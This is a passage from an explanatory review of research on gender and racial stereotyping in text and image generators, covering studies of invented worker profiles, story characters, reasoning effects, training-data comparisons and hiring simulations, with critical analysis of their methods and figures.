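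In *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases in health care*, Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 describe patients with particular diseases. Its descriptions exaggerated real differences between groups in how common each disease is.

### Invented workers in 41 occupations

In the largest study of this kind, *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium to generate profiles of people in 41 US occupations. They made 10,000 separate requests per occupation to each model except DeepSeek, which received 1,000. The paper reports over 1.5 million profiles, although these numbers give about 1.27 million. The researchers compared the profiles with US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures, not with the models' training data, so the study measures stereotype exaggeration rather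 than bias amplification.

Two of its measures describe how varied the profiles are within an occupation. The top-1 share is the proportion of profiles that have the most common gender or race. Entropy takes every category into account:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

Here p_i is the share of profiles in category i. With two genders, entropy is 1 for an even split, 0.47 for a split of 90 to 10, and 0 if everyone has the same gender. The table gives each model's top-1 share in its median occupation.

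| Model | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 99% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 89% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 100% | 97% |
| Mistral-medium | 100% | 86% |

In at least half of the occupations, DeepSeek and Mistral gave essentially every worker the same gender. Real occupations have an average gender entropy of 0.66, which corresponds to a split of about 83 to 17. The average was 0.30 for GPT-4 (about 95 to 5) and 0.15 for Mistral (about 98 to 2).

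Gemini was the exception for race, with an average entropy of 1.26, close to the real workforce's 1.31. The other three models averaged between 0.62 and 0.83. But Gemini still made 99.9% of its housekeepers and 96% of its cooks Hispanic.

### Shift and slope

Low variety does not reveal which group a model favours. To measure that, van der Linden and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts a group's share of the profiles, m, from its real share of the occupation, x:

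$$\ln\frac{m}{1-m}=\alpha+\beta\,(x-\tilde x)$$

Here x̃ is the group's real share in the median occupation. The shift, which comes from α, is how far the model's share lies above or below the real share at that point. The slope, which comes from β, is how quickly the model's share rises as the real share rises. If the model's share rises faster than the real share, the model exaggerates the differences between occupations.

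For women, the curve for all four models together is S-shaped. The second row below follows from the published coefficients.

| Women's real share of the occupation | 10% | 20% | 36% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's share on the fitted curve | 1% | 5% | 30% | 73% | 98% | 99.8% |

The paper summarises the slope as only 0.17 above parity, which seems to be an average of the curve's steep middle and flat ends. At the median occupation, where women are 36% of workers, the curve rises by about 2.8 points for each one-point increase in women's real share.

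The results for race were more extreme. All four models overstated the Hispanic share of housekeepers by roughly 48 percentage points. Averaged across occupations, the models' share of Black workers was 9 points below the real share. In the median occupation, about 11% of real workers are Black, but the fitted curve predicts 0.3%. In GPT-4's profiles, the few occupations with Black workers included security guard and bus driver. Because the models left Black workers out of most occupations, the slope for this group is below parity. Taken alone, that slope would suggest that the models weakened a stereotype.

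Some of the other racial figures are easy to misread. The models put white workers' share 31 points too low on average, but official statistics can count the same person as both white and Hispanic, and the models gave fewer than 1% of people more than one label. A model that describes a white Hispanic cook as simply "Hispanic" therefore adds to the apparent shortage of white workers. The models put Asian workers' share 12 points too high on average, yet three of the four gave them too small a share in the median occupation. The excess came from particular jobs, such as biologist, where Mistral overstated their share by 87 points.

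### Reversed majorities

Some of the concentration goes against real stereotypes. In 27 of the 164 combinations of occupation and model (16%), most of the profiles had the gender that is in the minority in the real workforce. Twenty of these reversals gave a male-dominated occupation a female majority, and seven gave a female-dominated occupation a male majority. Women are 23% of real chefs, but they made up 59% to 100% of the chefs in the four models' profiles. Gemini had the most reversals, with ten. In its profiles, 78% of engineers and 85% of software developers were women, compared with 15% and 20% in reality.

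The models did not exaggerate the gender gap in pay either. In the occupations with enough data, men's median earnings exceeded women's by a median of $7,592. In the profiles, the median gap was zero for three models and $750 for Gemini.

Whether the models describe too many women overall is less clear. In the median occupation, the published shifts for women are +10.7 points for GPT-4, +9.1 for DeepSeek, +6.9 for Mistral and −7.6 for Gemini. The published shift for the four models together is −6.1, although the separate figures average about +5. The paper does not explain this conflict, and it concludes that the models overrepresent women.

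The results probably depend on how the curve is fitted. The main results use robust regression, which gives less weight to unusual occupations, such as Gemini's mostly female engineers. The appendix also gives ordinary regression coefficients, which by a rough calculation put Gemini's shift at about +1 point and the other three models' shifts at about +10 each. The margins of error are at least 11 points, so none of the four shifts clearly differs from zero.

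The S-shape remains under the changed method for three of the models but nearly disappears for Gemini. On Gemini's ordinary curve, an occupation that is 10% women gets about 15%, and one that is 90% women gets about 88%. The curve is this close to the real percentages, even though Gemini's profiles are heavily one-sided, because its reversals offset its exaggerations.

### More women, in a familiar order

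Models overrepresent women more clearly when they write fiction about people at work. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, asked ten models to write the opening of a story about a character in each of 106 occupations. They collected 75 stories per occupation from each model and inferred each character's gender from the name, a method that was right for 98.8% of the stories they checked by hand. Women were typically 65% to more than 80% of a model's characters. Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, and men made up that share in only 5.

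The researchers also ranked the occupations from most male to most female and compared the order with two others. One came from labour statistics and the other from a 2003 study in which people rated how male or female each occupation seemed. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares every possible pair of occupations:

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

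All ten models matched the ratings more closely than the statistics. The difference was small for GPT-4o (0.57 against 0.54) and larger for Gemma 2 27B (0.72 against 0.62). A model can therefore add many women to almost every occupation while keeping the occupations in their stereotyped order.

The conclusion that models follow beliefs more than facts is less certain. The labour statistics group related jobs that the ratings keep separate, such as "writer" and "author", which may lower the statistics' agreement with the models. The order of jobs is also broadly similar in both sources, so a model that agrees closely with one is likely to agree closely with the other.

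### Talking animals

When the characters are animals, the models' default changes. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) gave six models the start of a story in which an animal announces that it must go somewhere. They varied the animal, the destination and the temperature, and collected 23,800 stories. The models used masculine pronouns for 40.6% of the animals and feminine ones for 2.2%, so 95% of the animals with a gender were male. They called the rest "it" or repeated the animal's name, apart from two stories that used "they".

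Both fiction studies tested GPT-4o. In the stories about occupations, the share of its characters who were men was on average 19 percentage points lower than labour statistics would suggest. In the animal stories, 93% of its gendered characters were male. A model's overall tendency to favour one gender therefore doesn't reliably predict what it will write in a different kind of story.

The study also compares the models with 1,327 people who completed almost the same story in an earlier survey. Of these people, 39.8% made the animal male and 13.4% made it female. Finkley and colleagues conclude that the models were six times less likely than people to imagine a female animal. But the people wrote only about a trip to the river, and the models made 2.8% of animals female in that story, so the like-for-like difference is nearly fivefold. In the river story, 92% of the models' gendered animals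 were male, compared with 75% of the people's. The respondents were volunteers recruited by a data-journalism site, so they may not represent the public.

In UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), senior researcher Melanie Walsh hypothesizes that developers' use of neutral wording to avoid gender bias has nearly erased female animals. The river stories fit this idea. Compared with the human survey, masculine animals were about a fifth less common in the models' stories, while feminine ones were about four fifths less common. If neutral wording had replaced both in equal proportion, the ratio between them would have stayed the same. The survey cannot confirm the cause, though, because it shows what people write rather than what the models wrote before developers trained them to be neutral. Walsh acknowledges that researchers can test these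 mostly proprietary models only from outside.

Giving the most likely answer every time can also hide differences between groups. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025) asked models to fill in personal details for people whose gender, race or age the prompt indicated. GPT-4o-mini made almost everyone politically liberal, including 99.8% of people with men's names and 100% of those with women's names. The measured gap between women and men would be close to zero, even though the model misdescribed the politics of both. Llama 3.1 70B made nearly all men and women liberal when the prompt stated their gender, but it made people conservative every time the prompt said they were baby boomers, which exaggerates a real difference between generations.

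### Why the output might be modal

Sampling settings, the easiest explanation to test, do not seem to be the main one. Finkley and colleagues ran most of their models at temperatures of 0.75, 1 and 1.25, and the balance of pronouns changed little. At a temperature of 1, the software draws from the model's own probabilities, so a model that describes women 99% of the time must already assign women about that probability. The default temperature for Mistral's model was 0.7, which would turn a 75% preference into about 83%, far short of 100%. Van der Linden and colleagues used only default settings, so the evidence from varying the temperature comes from a different task.

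Preference training is another possible cause. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further on judgements about which of several responses is better. These judgements compare individual responses, so they don't reward a good spread of descriptions across many responses, and a response that describes a typical nurse may look better than one that describes an unusual nurse.

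To look for the influence of preference training, Chen and colleagues compared GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini with GPT-2 XL, which predates its widespread use. Men were 82% of GPT-2 XL's main characters, whereas the newer models favoured women. The researchers think this validates their explanation, but the models also differ in size, age and training text. The comparison also measures only which gender a model favours, and a model can favour women without describing a woman every time. A proper test would compare the variety of one model's answers to the same prompts before and after preference training, which none of these studies did.

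Differences between recent models suggest that developers' choices matter. GPT-5.1 made 65% of its animals male, compared with 40% for GPT-4o from the same company. van der Linden and colleagues connect Gemini's more realistic racial mix, and its reversals, with Google's efforts to make the model's output more diverse. Differences in the original training text could also produce some of these results.

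The prompt may also contribute. A typical engineer is a reasonable reply to a request for one engineer's profile that does not mention variety. Independent random draws would produce roughly the right proportions, even though the model has no record in each new request of the 500 men it has already described. Van der Linden and colleagues propose comparing requests for "a typical" engineer with requests for "a random" one, but they used a single wording and have not run this test.

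### Reasoning and word associations

Many newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer, either because the user asks or because developers trained them to. These steps could help a model detect that it is relying on a stereotype. Researchers have tested this mainly with word associations, multiple-choice questions and simulated decisions. None of the studies below measured whether these steps make the people a model invents more varied.

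The word tests come from psychology. In the Implicit Association Test, people sort words as quickly as they can, and they tend to be faster when a pairing is familiar, such as men with careers, than when it is reversed. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, used a version without timing. A model receives a list of words about careers and families and writes a man's or a woman's name beside each. Its score is

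$$s=P(\text{man}\mid\text{career word})+P(\text{woman}\mid\text{family word})-1$$

A score of 1 means that every choice follows the stereotype, 0 means no overall link, and −1 means that every choice reverses it. The table gives average scores over 15 stereotypes about gender, race, religion and health.

| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
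| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The result for Claude is the most convincing, because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model. The first row compares two different models, so reasoning may not explain the whole drop. The small change for Gemini was not statistically significant.

Apsel and Jones repeated the test with neutral words that usually appear near positive or negative ones, such as "restore" and "cause". Reasoning did not significantly change these associations in any model, so it does not seem to weaken learned associations in general. The researchers suggest that reasoning may draw on values about social groups that developers taught the model, which could also explain why the effect varies between companies.

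Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, measured how much models reasoned rather than what they answered. They told models to sort names by a rule that, for example, paired men with careers in one condition and with family in the other. OpenAI's o3-mini used 53% more reasoning tokens on average when the rule went against the usual association. In the tests of race and gender, Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead used more tokens when the rule followed the stereotype. It also refused 21% of all requests, and 84% of its refusals came when the rule followed the stereotype, whereas 85% of o3-mini's refusals came when the rule went against it. Longer reasoning shows that a model handles the two rules differently, but the rule fixed the correct answer in advance, so the test cannot show whether reasoning makes answers fairer.

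Step-by-step reasoning has mixed effects on how models answer multiple-choice questions about stereotypes. Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, gave five open models questions that lacked the information needed to choose between a stereotyped and an anti-stereotyped answer, so the right response was that the answer was unknown. On one set of questions, prompting for step-by-step reasoning raised Mistral-7B's share of right responses from 64% to 95%. On another set, it lowered the share from 85% to 68% for QwQ, a model trained specifically to reason. Wu, Nian and colleagues, in *Does Reasoning Introduce Bias?*, describe how stereotyped reasoning steps can reinforce an association and lead to a misleading conclusion.

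Pearman and colleagues also trained probes on the models' internal features and concluded that bias remains there after reasoning. But the probes predicted which kind of answer the model would choose, including "unknown". Their success shows that the features contain information about the coming answer, which is weaker evidence than finding a stereotype in the features when the answer is unbiased.

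### From associations to decisions

A model that links women's names with family words will not necessarily reject women who apply for jobs. Lee and Lai cite earlier research in which tests for biased associations and tests for biased decisions were correlated, but that correlation does not show how much, if at all, the associations affect decisions.

A model can also look fair when questioned directly but make different choices when simulating people from different groups. Li, Shirado and Das (2025), in *Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, had six models, up to GPT-4o, invent people of a given gender, race or political view and then make a choice as each person, such as whether to leave home before a possible flood. They measured the gap between the groups that made a choice most and least often. The gaps were significant in nearly all the simulations, even though direct questions to the most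 advanced models revealed little bias. They were mostly in the same direction as the gaps found in studies of real people, but much larger.

Modal output could produce this result, because giving everyone their group's typical choice widens the gap between groups, as the gender-only rule did with the 80 photographs. The instructions may have encouraged this by having the model describe, before it chose, how likely each person was to evacuate. The simulation also measures what a model predicts members of a group will do, which is different from how it would treat them as applicants or patients.

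In *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to write programs that score job candidates, college applicants or patients. They counted a program as biased if it gave different points for different values of a sensitive attribute such as gender, race or income. Reasoning cut the share of biased programs from 64% to 40% on average, but the programs that remained biased were no less biased. Models prompted to reason improved more than models trained to reason. A standard measure of code quality fell from 0.72 to 0.59.

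These percentages do not estimate how often models discriminate in ordinary use. The unfinished programs listed the sensitive attributes among their inputs, which may have prompted the models to use them, and the models were fairly small. The measure also counts extra points for a disadvantaged group as bias, so it does not measure stereotyping alone. Still, one biased answer from a model can affect many people, because a program applies its rules to everyone it scores.

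Biased reasoning often came before biased code, but the code was sometimes biased even when the reasoning was not. Sun and colleagues built a tool that detects biased reasoning and rewrites it before the model writes the program, which reduced bias by 84% on average with little loss of quality. This result is better evidence than the correlation that the reasoning influences the code, but the tool also steers the model towards fair code, which may account for part of the improvement.

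## Image generators and the question of which data to compare with

The audit of invented workers compared language models only with labour statistics. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, can also be compared with its training data. Its developers trained it on LAION-5B, a public collection of captioned web pictures, so researchers can count the women and men in both the training pictures and the generated ones. The same generated images can exaggerate a stereotype relative to either the labour statistics or the training data while softening it relative to the other.

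Stable Diffusion uses a text encoder to turn a prompt into numbers, then builds a picture from random noise to match them. Each random start gives a different picture, so the model doesn't have to draw a man every time.

### Why captions mention gender

For *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) generated images of people in 62 occupations. They made 500 images per occupation with each of four prompts, which asked for a photo of the person's face, a portrait photo, a photo of the person smiling or a photo of the person at work. From the training data, they took 500 random captions that named each occupation, along with the matching pictures. They used the image model CLIP to classify each person's gender. They kept only pictures with one face and a confident classification.

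If G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T the percentage in the training pictures, the amplification for an occupation is

$$A=|G-50|-|T-50|$$

Amplification here means how much further the gender split is from even in the generated images than in the training images, a measure adapted from one that Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2017. Women were 15% of the CEOs in the training images and 2.6% of those that Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated from the face prompt. The distance from an even split therefore grew from 35 to 47.4 percentage points, an amplification of 12.4 points. The average over all occupations and prompts was 12.57 points.

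But 59.5% of the training captions indicate the person's gender through a word such as "woman", a pronoun or a first name, while the prompts never do. People also seem to mention gender more often when it is unexpected. Among the training pictures of mechanics, 68% of the captions for women indicate gender, compared with 30% of those for men.

This changes what a model should draw when a prompt doesn't state gender. Women are 17.6% of the mechanics in the training pictures, so 1,000 pictures would show about 176 women and 824 men. If we remove the pictures whose captions state gender, about 56 women and 577 men remain, and women's share falls to 9%. A model that had perfectly learned the relationship between captions and pictures would therefore draw a woman for 9% of plain "mechanic" prompts. Compared with all the training pictures, it would seem to have halved the share of women, even though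 training had not exaggerated the imbalance.

Seshadri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison without the captions that state gender. They also used the 500 captions closest in wording and meaning to the prompts, which helps when job titles are ambiguous. For example, random captions containing "president" include the president of Planned Parenthood and a basketball executive, while the closest captions are mostly about heads of state, which is also what the model draws. The table gives the average amplification in percentage points.

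| Training captions used | Face | Portrait | Smiling | At work | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All that name the job | 10.24 | 17.57 | 10.77 | 11.68 | 12.57 |
| Those that do not state gender | 6.49 | 13.58 | 7.09 | 7.49 | 8.66 |
| Those most like the prompts | 3.59 | 12.62 | 5.58 | 5.27 | 6.76 |
| Both corrections | 1.11 | 8.72 | 3.06 | 4.05 | 4.35 |

The two corrections together remove about two thirds of the apparent amplification.

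### Training captions as prompts

The researchers also removed the mismatch by using the training captions as prompts. Average amplification fell to 0.68 points. The figure is low partly because the model drew the stated gender 98.4% of the time when a caption gave one. For captions that did not state gender, amplification was 2.05 points. Even these captions often contain hints about gender, such as a mention of a beard, and the model had already trained on them. Seshadri and colleagues treat the result as a lower bound, since few users would write such prompts.

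Some of the amplification remains unexplained. After both corrections, it was statistically compatible with zero for the face and smiling prompts, but not for the portrait and work prompts. Small changes in wording had large effects on the share of women in the images. Women were 30% of the accountants generated from the face prompt and 3% of those from the portrait prompt. They were 9% of attorneys from the portrait prompt and 65% from the work prompt. The text encoder may also add its own associations, but the researchers could not measure its contribution because it came from CLIP, whose training data are not public.

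The averages also exclude every occupation whose majority gender differed between the training pictures and the generated ones. Five occupations switched for all four prompts in both versions of the model tested: assistant, author, dentist, painter and supervisor. Women were 65% of supervisors in the training pictures but 5 to 18% of those generated by version 1.4. Many other occupations switched for a particular prompt. With the face prompt, 82.5% of the surgeons generated by version 1.4 were women, compared with 30% in the training pictures.

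Because of these exclusions, the figure of 12.57 describes only the occupations that kept their direction. By the published percentages, the exclusions remove 14 of the 62 occupations for the face prompt and 16 for the portrait prompt. If we put them back and count how much the original majority's share grew or shrank, as the 2017 measure does, the uncorrected averages fall from 10.2 points to about 1 for the face prompt and from 17.6 to about 6 for the portrait prompt. The model pushed many occupations towards an extreme, but quite often towards the opposite extreme from the one in its data.

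Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, examined far more categories. They labelled the people in an entire earlier LAION collection and used it as a stand-in for Stable Diffusion's training data. Across social categories such as "sailor" and "homeowner", a linear fit to women's share of the training pictures explained about 64% of the variation in their share of the generated ones. This is good evidence that the data shape the model's associations, but it does not show whether the model exaggerates the imbalances in the data, because a straight line would still fit perfectly if the model doubled every category's distance from an even split.

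### Five occupations and four yardsticks

Generated images can also be compared with workforce statistics and public beliefs. For *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*, Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026) asked 719 Americans to estimate how many people in several roles are men. The table shows these estimates beside the US workforce figures from Gupta and Brown's *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) and the shares in Seshadri and colleagues. All figures are percentages of women, and the first column is the average across the four prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

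| Occupation | Generated images | All training captions | Captions without stated gender | US workforce | Public estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanic | 9 | 18 | 9 | 4 | – |
| Engineer | 1 | 21 | 10 | 16 | – |
| CEO | 5 | 15 | – | 31 | 20 |
| Firefighter | 5 | 15 | – | 8 | 18 |
| Nurse | 100 | 89 | – | 87 | 76 |

Images of mechanics illustrate the problem best. The generated images exaggerate the male majority compared with all the training pictures but, by the calculation above, roughly match those whose captions leave gender out. They also show more than twice the real share of women among mechanics. For engineers, by contrast, the generated images show too few women by every available standard.

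A difference from the workforce has two parts. If W is the percentage of women in the workforce, then

$$G-W=(T-W)+(G-T)$$

For CEOs, women's share of the generated images is 26 percentage points below their share of the workforce. Their share of the training pictures is already about 16 points below it, and their share of the generated images is another 10 points lower. For firefighters, women's share of the training pictures is higher than their share of the workforce, but their share of the generated images is lower than in the training pictures.

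Even the workforce figure depends on who is counted. Women are 31% of US chief executives in the official statistics, but Richter and colleagues note that they lead only about 10% of Fortune 500 companies. Public estimates are a poor guide to the workforce, since Americans overestimated the share of women among firefighters and underestimated it among nurses, but they are still relevant to what viewers expect. When Richter and colleagues showed participants images with different gender mixes and asked which were appropriate, participants preferred a mix close to what people believed to be real, although for CEOs and nurses it was somewhat nearer to an even split.

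*Demographic Disparities in AI-Generated Versus Search-Engine-Sourced Images of Ophthalmologists* (Gandhi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) found that men were 69% of the eye doctors in images from four generators. That is more than in web search results (64%) but less than in the profession (71% in Canada and 73% in the United States). The share varied widely between generators, from 54% for Firefly to 84% for Grok-2.

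### Comparisons with the workforce

In the best-known early audit, *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022), Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate 100 faces for each of ten occupations and compared them with US labour statistics. The model made 99% of software developers white, compared with 56% of real ones, and made every nurse, housekeeper and flight attendant a woman. It also made most cooks non-white and most chefs white, which reverses the true difference rather than exaggerating it, since a larger share of real cooks than of real chefs are white. Because the study covered only ten occupations, some chosen for their imbalance, it shows that the model can exaggerate real differences but not how often it does.

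Later audits cover more models, but they often equate an excess of men with a stronger stereotype. *Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership* provides figures that separate the two. Men are 73% of real hospital CEOs and 9% of chief nursing officers, a gap of 64 percentage points. DALL-E made 100% of the CEOs and 46% of the nursing officers men, so it overrepresented men in both roles but narrowed the gap to 54 points. Midjourney made 96% of the CEOs and 7% of the nursing officers men, which widened the gap to 89 points.

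The same distinction changes how to interpret *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025). Contreras gave 13 commercial generators 75 prompts, each describing a person at work without stating gender.

| Type of occupation | Men in the US workforce | Men in the images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically male | 81.1% | 93.0% | +11.9 points |
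| Neither | 49.8% | 68.3% | +18.5 points |
| Stereotypically female | 17.0% | 22.5% | +5.5 points |

Contreras concludes that the models amplify stereotypes, and for the male occupations they clearly did. For the female ones, Contreras describes a shortage of men, but the paper's averages show a small excess that was not statistically significant. The gap between the two types of occupation grew only from 64 points to 70.5. The models mainly tended to draw more men in every kind of job, most of all in occupations without a strong stereotype.

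Individual models differed greatly. Runway's Gen-4 stereotyped the most, drawing men for 96% of the male occupations and 4% of the female ones, even though its overall share of men was close to even at 47%, the lowest in the test. Amazon's Nova Canvas drew men for 64% and 37.5%, a smaller gap than in the real workforce. These figures are rough, because each model drew only one image per prompt. Contreras also relied on language models to look up the labour statistics, and works for Aymara, the company behind the evaluation tool.

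Gupta and Brown tested four versions of Stable Diffusion on 20 occupations, with 100 images per occupation from each version. In these male-dominated or evenly split occupations, every version drew more men than the workforce has:

| Occupation | Men in the US workforce | Men in the images, across versions |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer | 78% | 97–100% |
| Engineer | 84% | 96–97% |
| Firefighter | 92% | 94–100% |
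| Scientist | 52% | 82–99% |

Calculated from their published averages, the excess of men across the ten occupations they classed as male is 13 to 17 points, depending on the version, which is close to the 12 points in Contreras's test. Newer versions did not improve steadily. Men's share of all the images rose from 77% in version 1.5 to 81% in SDXL, then fell to 70% in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium.

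Their results for female-dominated occupations are harder to trust. Gupta and Brown report that men appeared in 58% of these images, including 35% of the nurses from version 1.5. Seshadri and colleagues found no men among that version's nurses with any of their four prompts. For teachers, Gupta and Brown found a large majority of men, while Seshadri and colleagues found a majority of women. The prompts differed somewhat, and Seshadri and colleagues discarded unclear faces, but neither difference seems enough to explain the conflict. The software that Gupta and Brown used to classify gender may have labelled many women as men, but one of the authors checked 50 images by hand and disagreed with only two of its labels.

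Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026), in *BAFIS*, reached a different conclusion when they compared five generators with German labour statistics. They found no overall exaggeration of gender differences, and all but one of the models drew fewer men in technical fields than the statistics suggest. But they compared broad sectors, and the official categories matched their 151 occupations only loosely. A model could draw only men in one occupation and only women in another, and the sector average would still look realistic. Some of the German prompts also used the feminine form of a job title, which specifies a woman and may have made the totals more balanced.

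### Does the cause matter to the user?

Bianchi and colleagues argue that simple prompts matter because ordinary people can easily write them. If someone types "a photo of an engineer" and sees only men, it makes no difference to them whether the model learned badly or the training captions were written differently from the prompt. Seshadri and colleagues accept much of this, and say their corrections improve the measurement but don't reduce the gap between how people write captions and how they write prompts.

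The wording of a short prompt still affects the result. Kamali, Nasiri and Kamali (2026), in *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI*, asked Midjourney for people in 67 occupations, once by job title and once by a description of the role. Men appeared in 82% of the images when the prompt named the job and 66% when it described the role. The gender shown changed for 15 occupations, 13 of them from a man with the job title to a woman with the description. But a description can also suggest a different job. "Someone who helps people in hospital" stood for a doctor, though it fits a nurse equally well. None of these audits used a sample of real users' prompts, so they don't show how often users see the exaggeration.

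Seshadri and colleagues have the better evidence on whether training made the model's associations stronger than those in its data. Most of the amplification they first measured came from comparing prompts with captions of a different kind, and a comparison with labour statistics cannot test this question. The remaining 4.35 points may include some real amplification. The audits are better evidence of what users see, at least for male-dominated occupations, where two of them independently found that men were overrepresented by more than ten points. The evidence that generators in general exaggerate is weak for female-dominated occupations.

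The cause does matter to a developer who wants to change the images. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting training captions to resemble people's prompts. If captions stated gender as often for male mechanics as for female ones, a model that learned the data perfectly would draw women for about 18% of "mechanic" prompts that don't mention gender, instead of 9%. Its images would then match the training pictures, but women's share would be more than four times their share of real American mechanics.

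## Biases a model forms from its own choices

Bias amplification needs an existing correlation. When Hall and colleagues made their artificial groups unrelated to the label, their image classifiers did not amplify bias. But a model that acts on the results of its own earlier decisions can come to treat groups differently even when neither its training data nor the world links group and role. Its choices determine what data it gets next, so a few chance results can create a link between group and role.

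### How a lucky start becomes a stereotype

An employer who hires one of four applicants learns how that person performs, and never learns how the other three would have done. Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022), in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration*, argue that this alone can produce false beliefs about groups, even in a decision-maker with no prejudice and a perfect memory. They simulated a player who chooses a partner from one of four groups 40 times. Every partner helps with probability 0.9, whatever the group. After s successes and f failures with a group, the player's estimate of its success rate is

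$$\frac{s+1}{s+f+2}$$

The player's estimated success rate for each of the four groups starts at 0.5. One success raises a group's estimate to 0.67 and a second raises it to 0.75, which makes the player more likely to choose that group again. After 20 successes and one failure, the estimate is 0.91, close to the truth. The estimate for a group the player has never tried stays at 0.5, so that group looks much worse.

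The researchers then had 2,404 people play a similar game in two online experiments. Participants visited a fictional place called Toma City, where the helpers came from four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In the larger experiment, people who chose their own helpers guessed that their favourite group would succeed 84 times out of 100 and their least favourite 52 times. People who met helpers at random guessed 90 and 68, so part of the gap comes from ranking four noisy impressions.

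Other participants made no choices and only watched someone else's choices and results. Their guesses ranged from 89 down to 54, slightly further apart than the choosers' guesses. The one-sided sample therefore matters more than the experience of choosing. A language model that reads a record of past decisions is in much the same position as these onlookers.

### The hiring game

Bai, Griffiths and Fiske (2025), in *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence*, turned this into a hiring game with 1,310 participants. Participants fill 20 jobs for the mayor of Toma City. The jobs are of four kinds, which differ in how much competence and warmth people expect of them. Doctors, for example, rate high on both, lawyers only on competence, childcare aides only on warmth, and janitors on neither. Each round offers one vacancy and one applicant from each group.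 The participant picks an applicant, learns whether the hire succeeded, and earns a point if so. Participants don't know that every applicant has a 90% chance of success at every job.

Participants who made their own hiring choices spread the groups across jobs much less evenly than a mayor who hired at random. They also rated the groups as further apart in competence and trustworthiness than people who had watched the mayor did. Participants generalised between similar jobs, so someone who found that Rekus made good custodians might hire Rekus as cashiers and dishwashers without having tried them in those jobs. A preference for one group can grow in this way into different stereotypes, in which one group seems capable but cold and another kind but incapable.

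Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, gave the same game to language models, with 30 games of 40 rounds for each model and style of prompt. The record of earlier hires stays in the conversation, and the model's weights do not change. To measure sorting, the researchers compute the entropy H of each group's hires across the four kinds of job, average it over the groups and subtract it from the maximum, which is 2. Averaged over games, this gives the stratification index:

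$$\text{SI}=2-\frac{1}{4}\sum_{g}H(p_g)$$

Here p_g is the distribution of group g's hires. The index is 0 if every group's hires are spread evenly and 2 if each group does only one kind of job. The last column gives a rough translation of the scores, assuming each group has one main kind of job and its other hires are spread evenly.

| Who chose | Stratification index | Share of a group's hires in its main kind of job |
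|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 | – |
| People | 0.84 | 77% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, with reasoning prompt | 0.89 | 78% |
| Average of leading models | 1.39 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, without reasoning | 1.79 | 97% |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 | 98% |

Random assignment scores above 0 because about ten hires per group rarely divide evenly among four kinds of job. The January 2026 revision of the paper adds experiments on real racial groups and on unequal success rates, but its averages for people, random assignment and leading models are the same as in the first version.

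### Learned in the game or in training?

The models might have had these associations before the games began, for instance because "Tufa" resembles a real name. To check this, Wu and colleagues compared the jobs that the same group received in different games. Their measure, the group assignment stochasticity index, is 0 if a group's jobs are distributed identically every time and 1 if they never overlap. It averaged 0.52 for the models and 0.47 for people. The researchers conclude that the models formed most of the pattern anew in each game.

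To test real groups, they replaced the invented groups with White, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants, and the jobs with ones stereotypically linked to each group. The models sorted applicants by group about as strongly as before, but in much the same way every time.

| Model and prompt | Variation between games, invented groups | Variation between games, real groups |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct answer | 0.56 | 0.14 |
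| GPT-4o, with reasoning | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, direct answer | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 0.60 | 0.30 |

With real groups, then, the models were mostly repeating associations from training, and the game adds little to what simpler audits already find.

The evidence is weaker for the two models that sorted most. If o3 gave each group a new niche at random in every game, a group would get the same niche in only a quarter of the comparisons, and the measure would be about 0.7, but it was 0.48. For Claude Sonnet 4 without reasoning it was 0.30, as low as for Gemini with real racial groups, so some of the two models' sorting seems to recur across games. The group names may not be the cause, because the prompt lists both the groups and the kinds of job in a fixed order, and a model could match the first group with the first kind of job.

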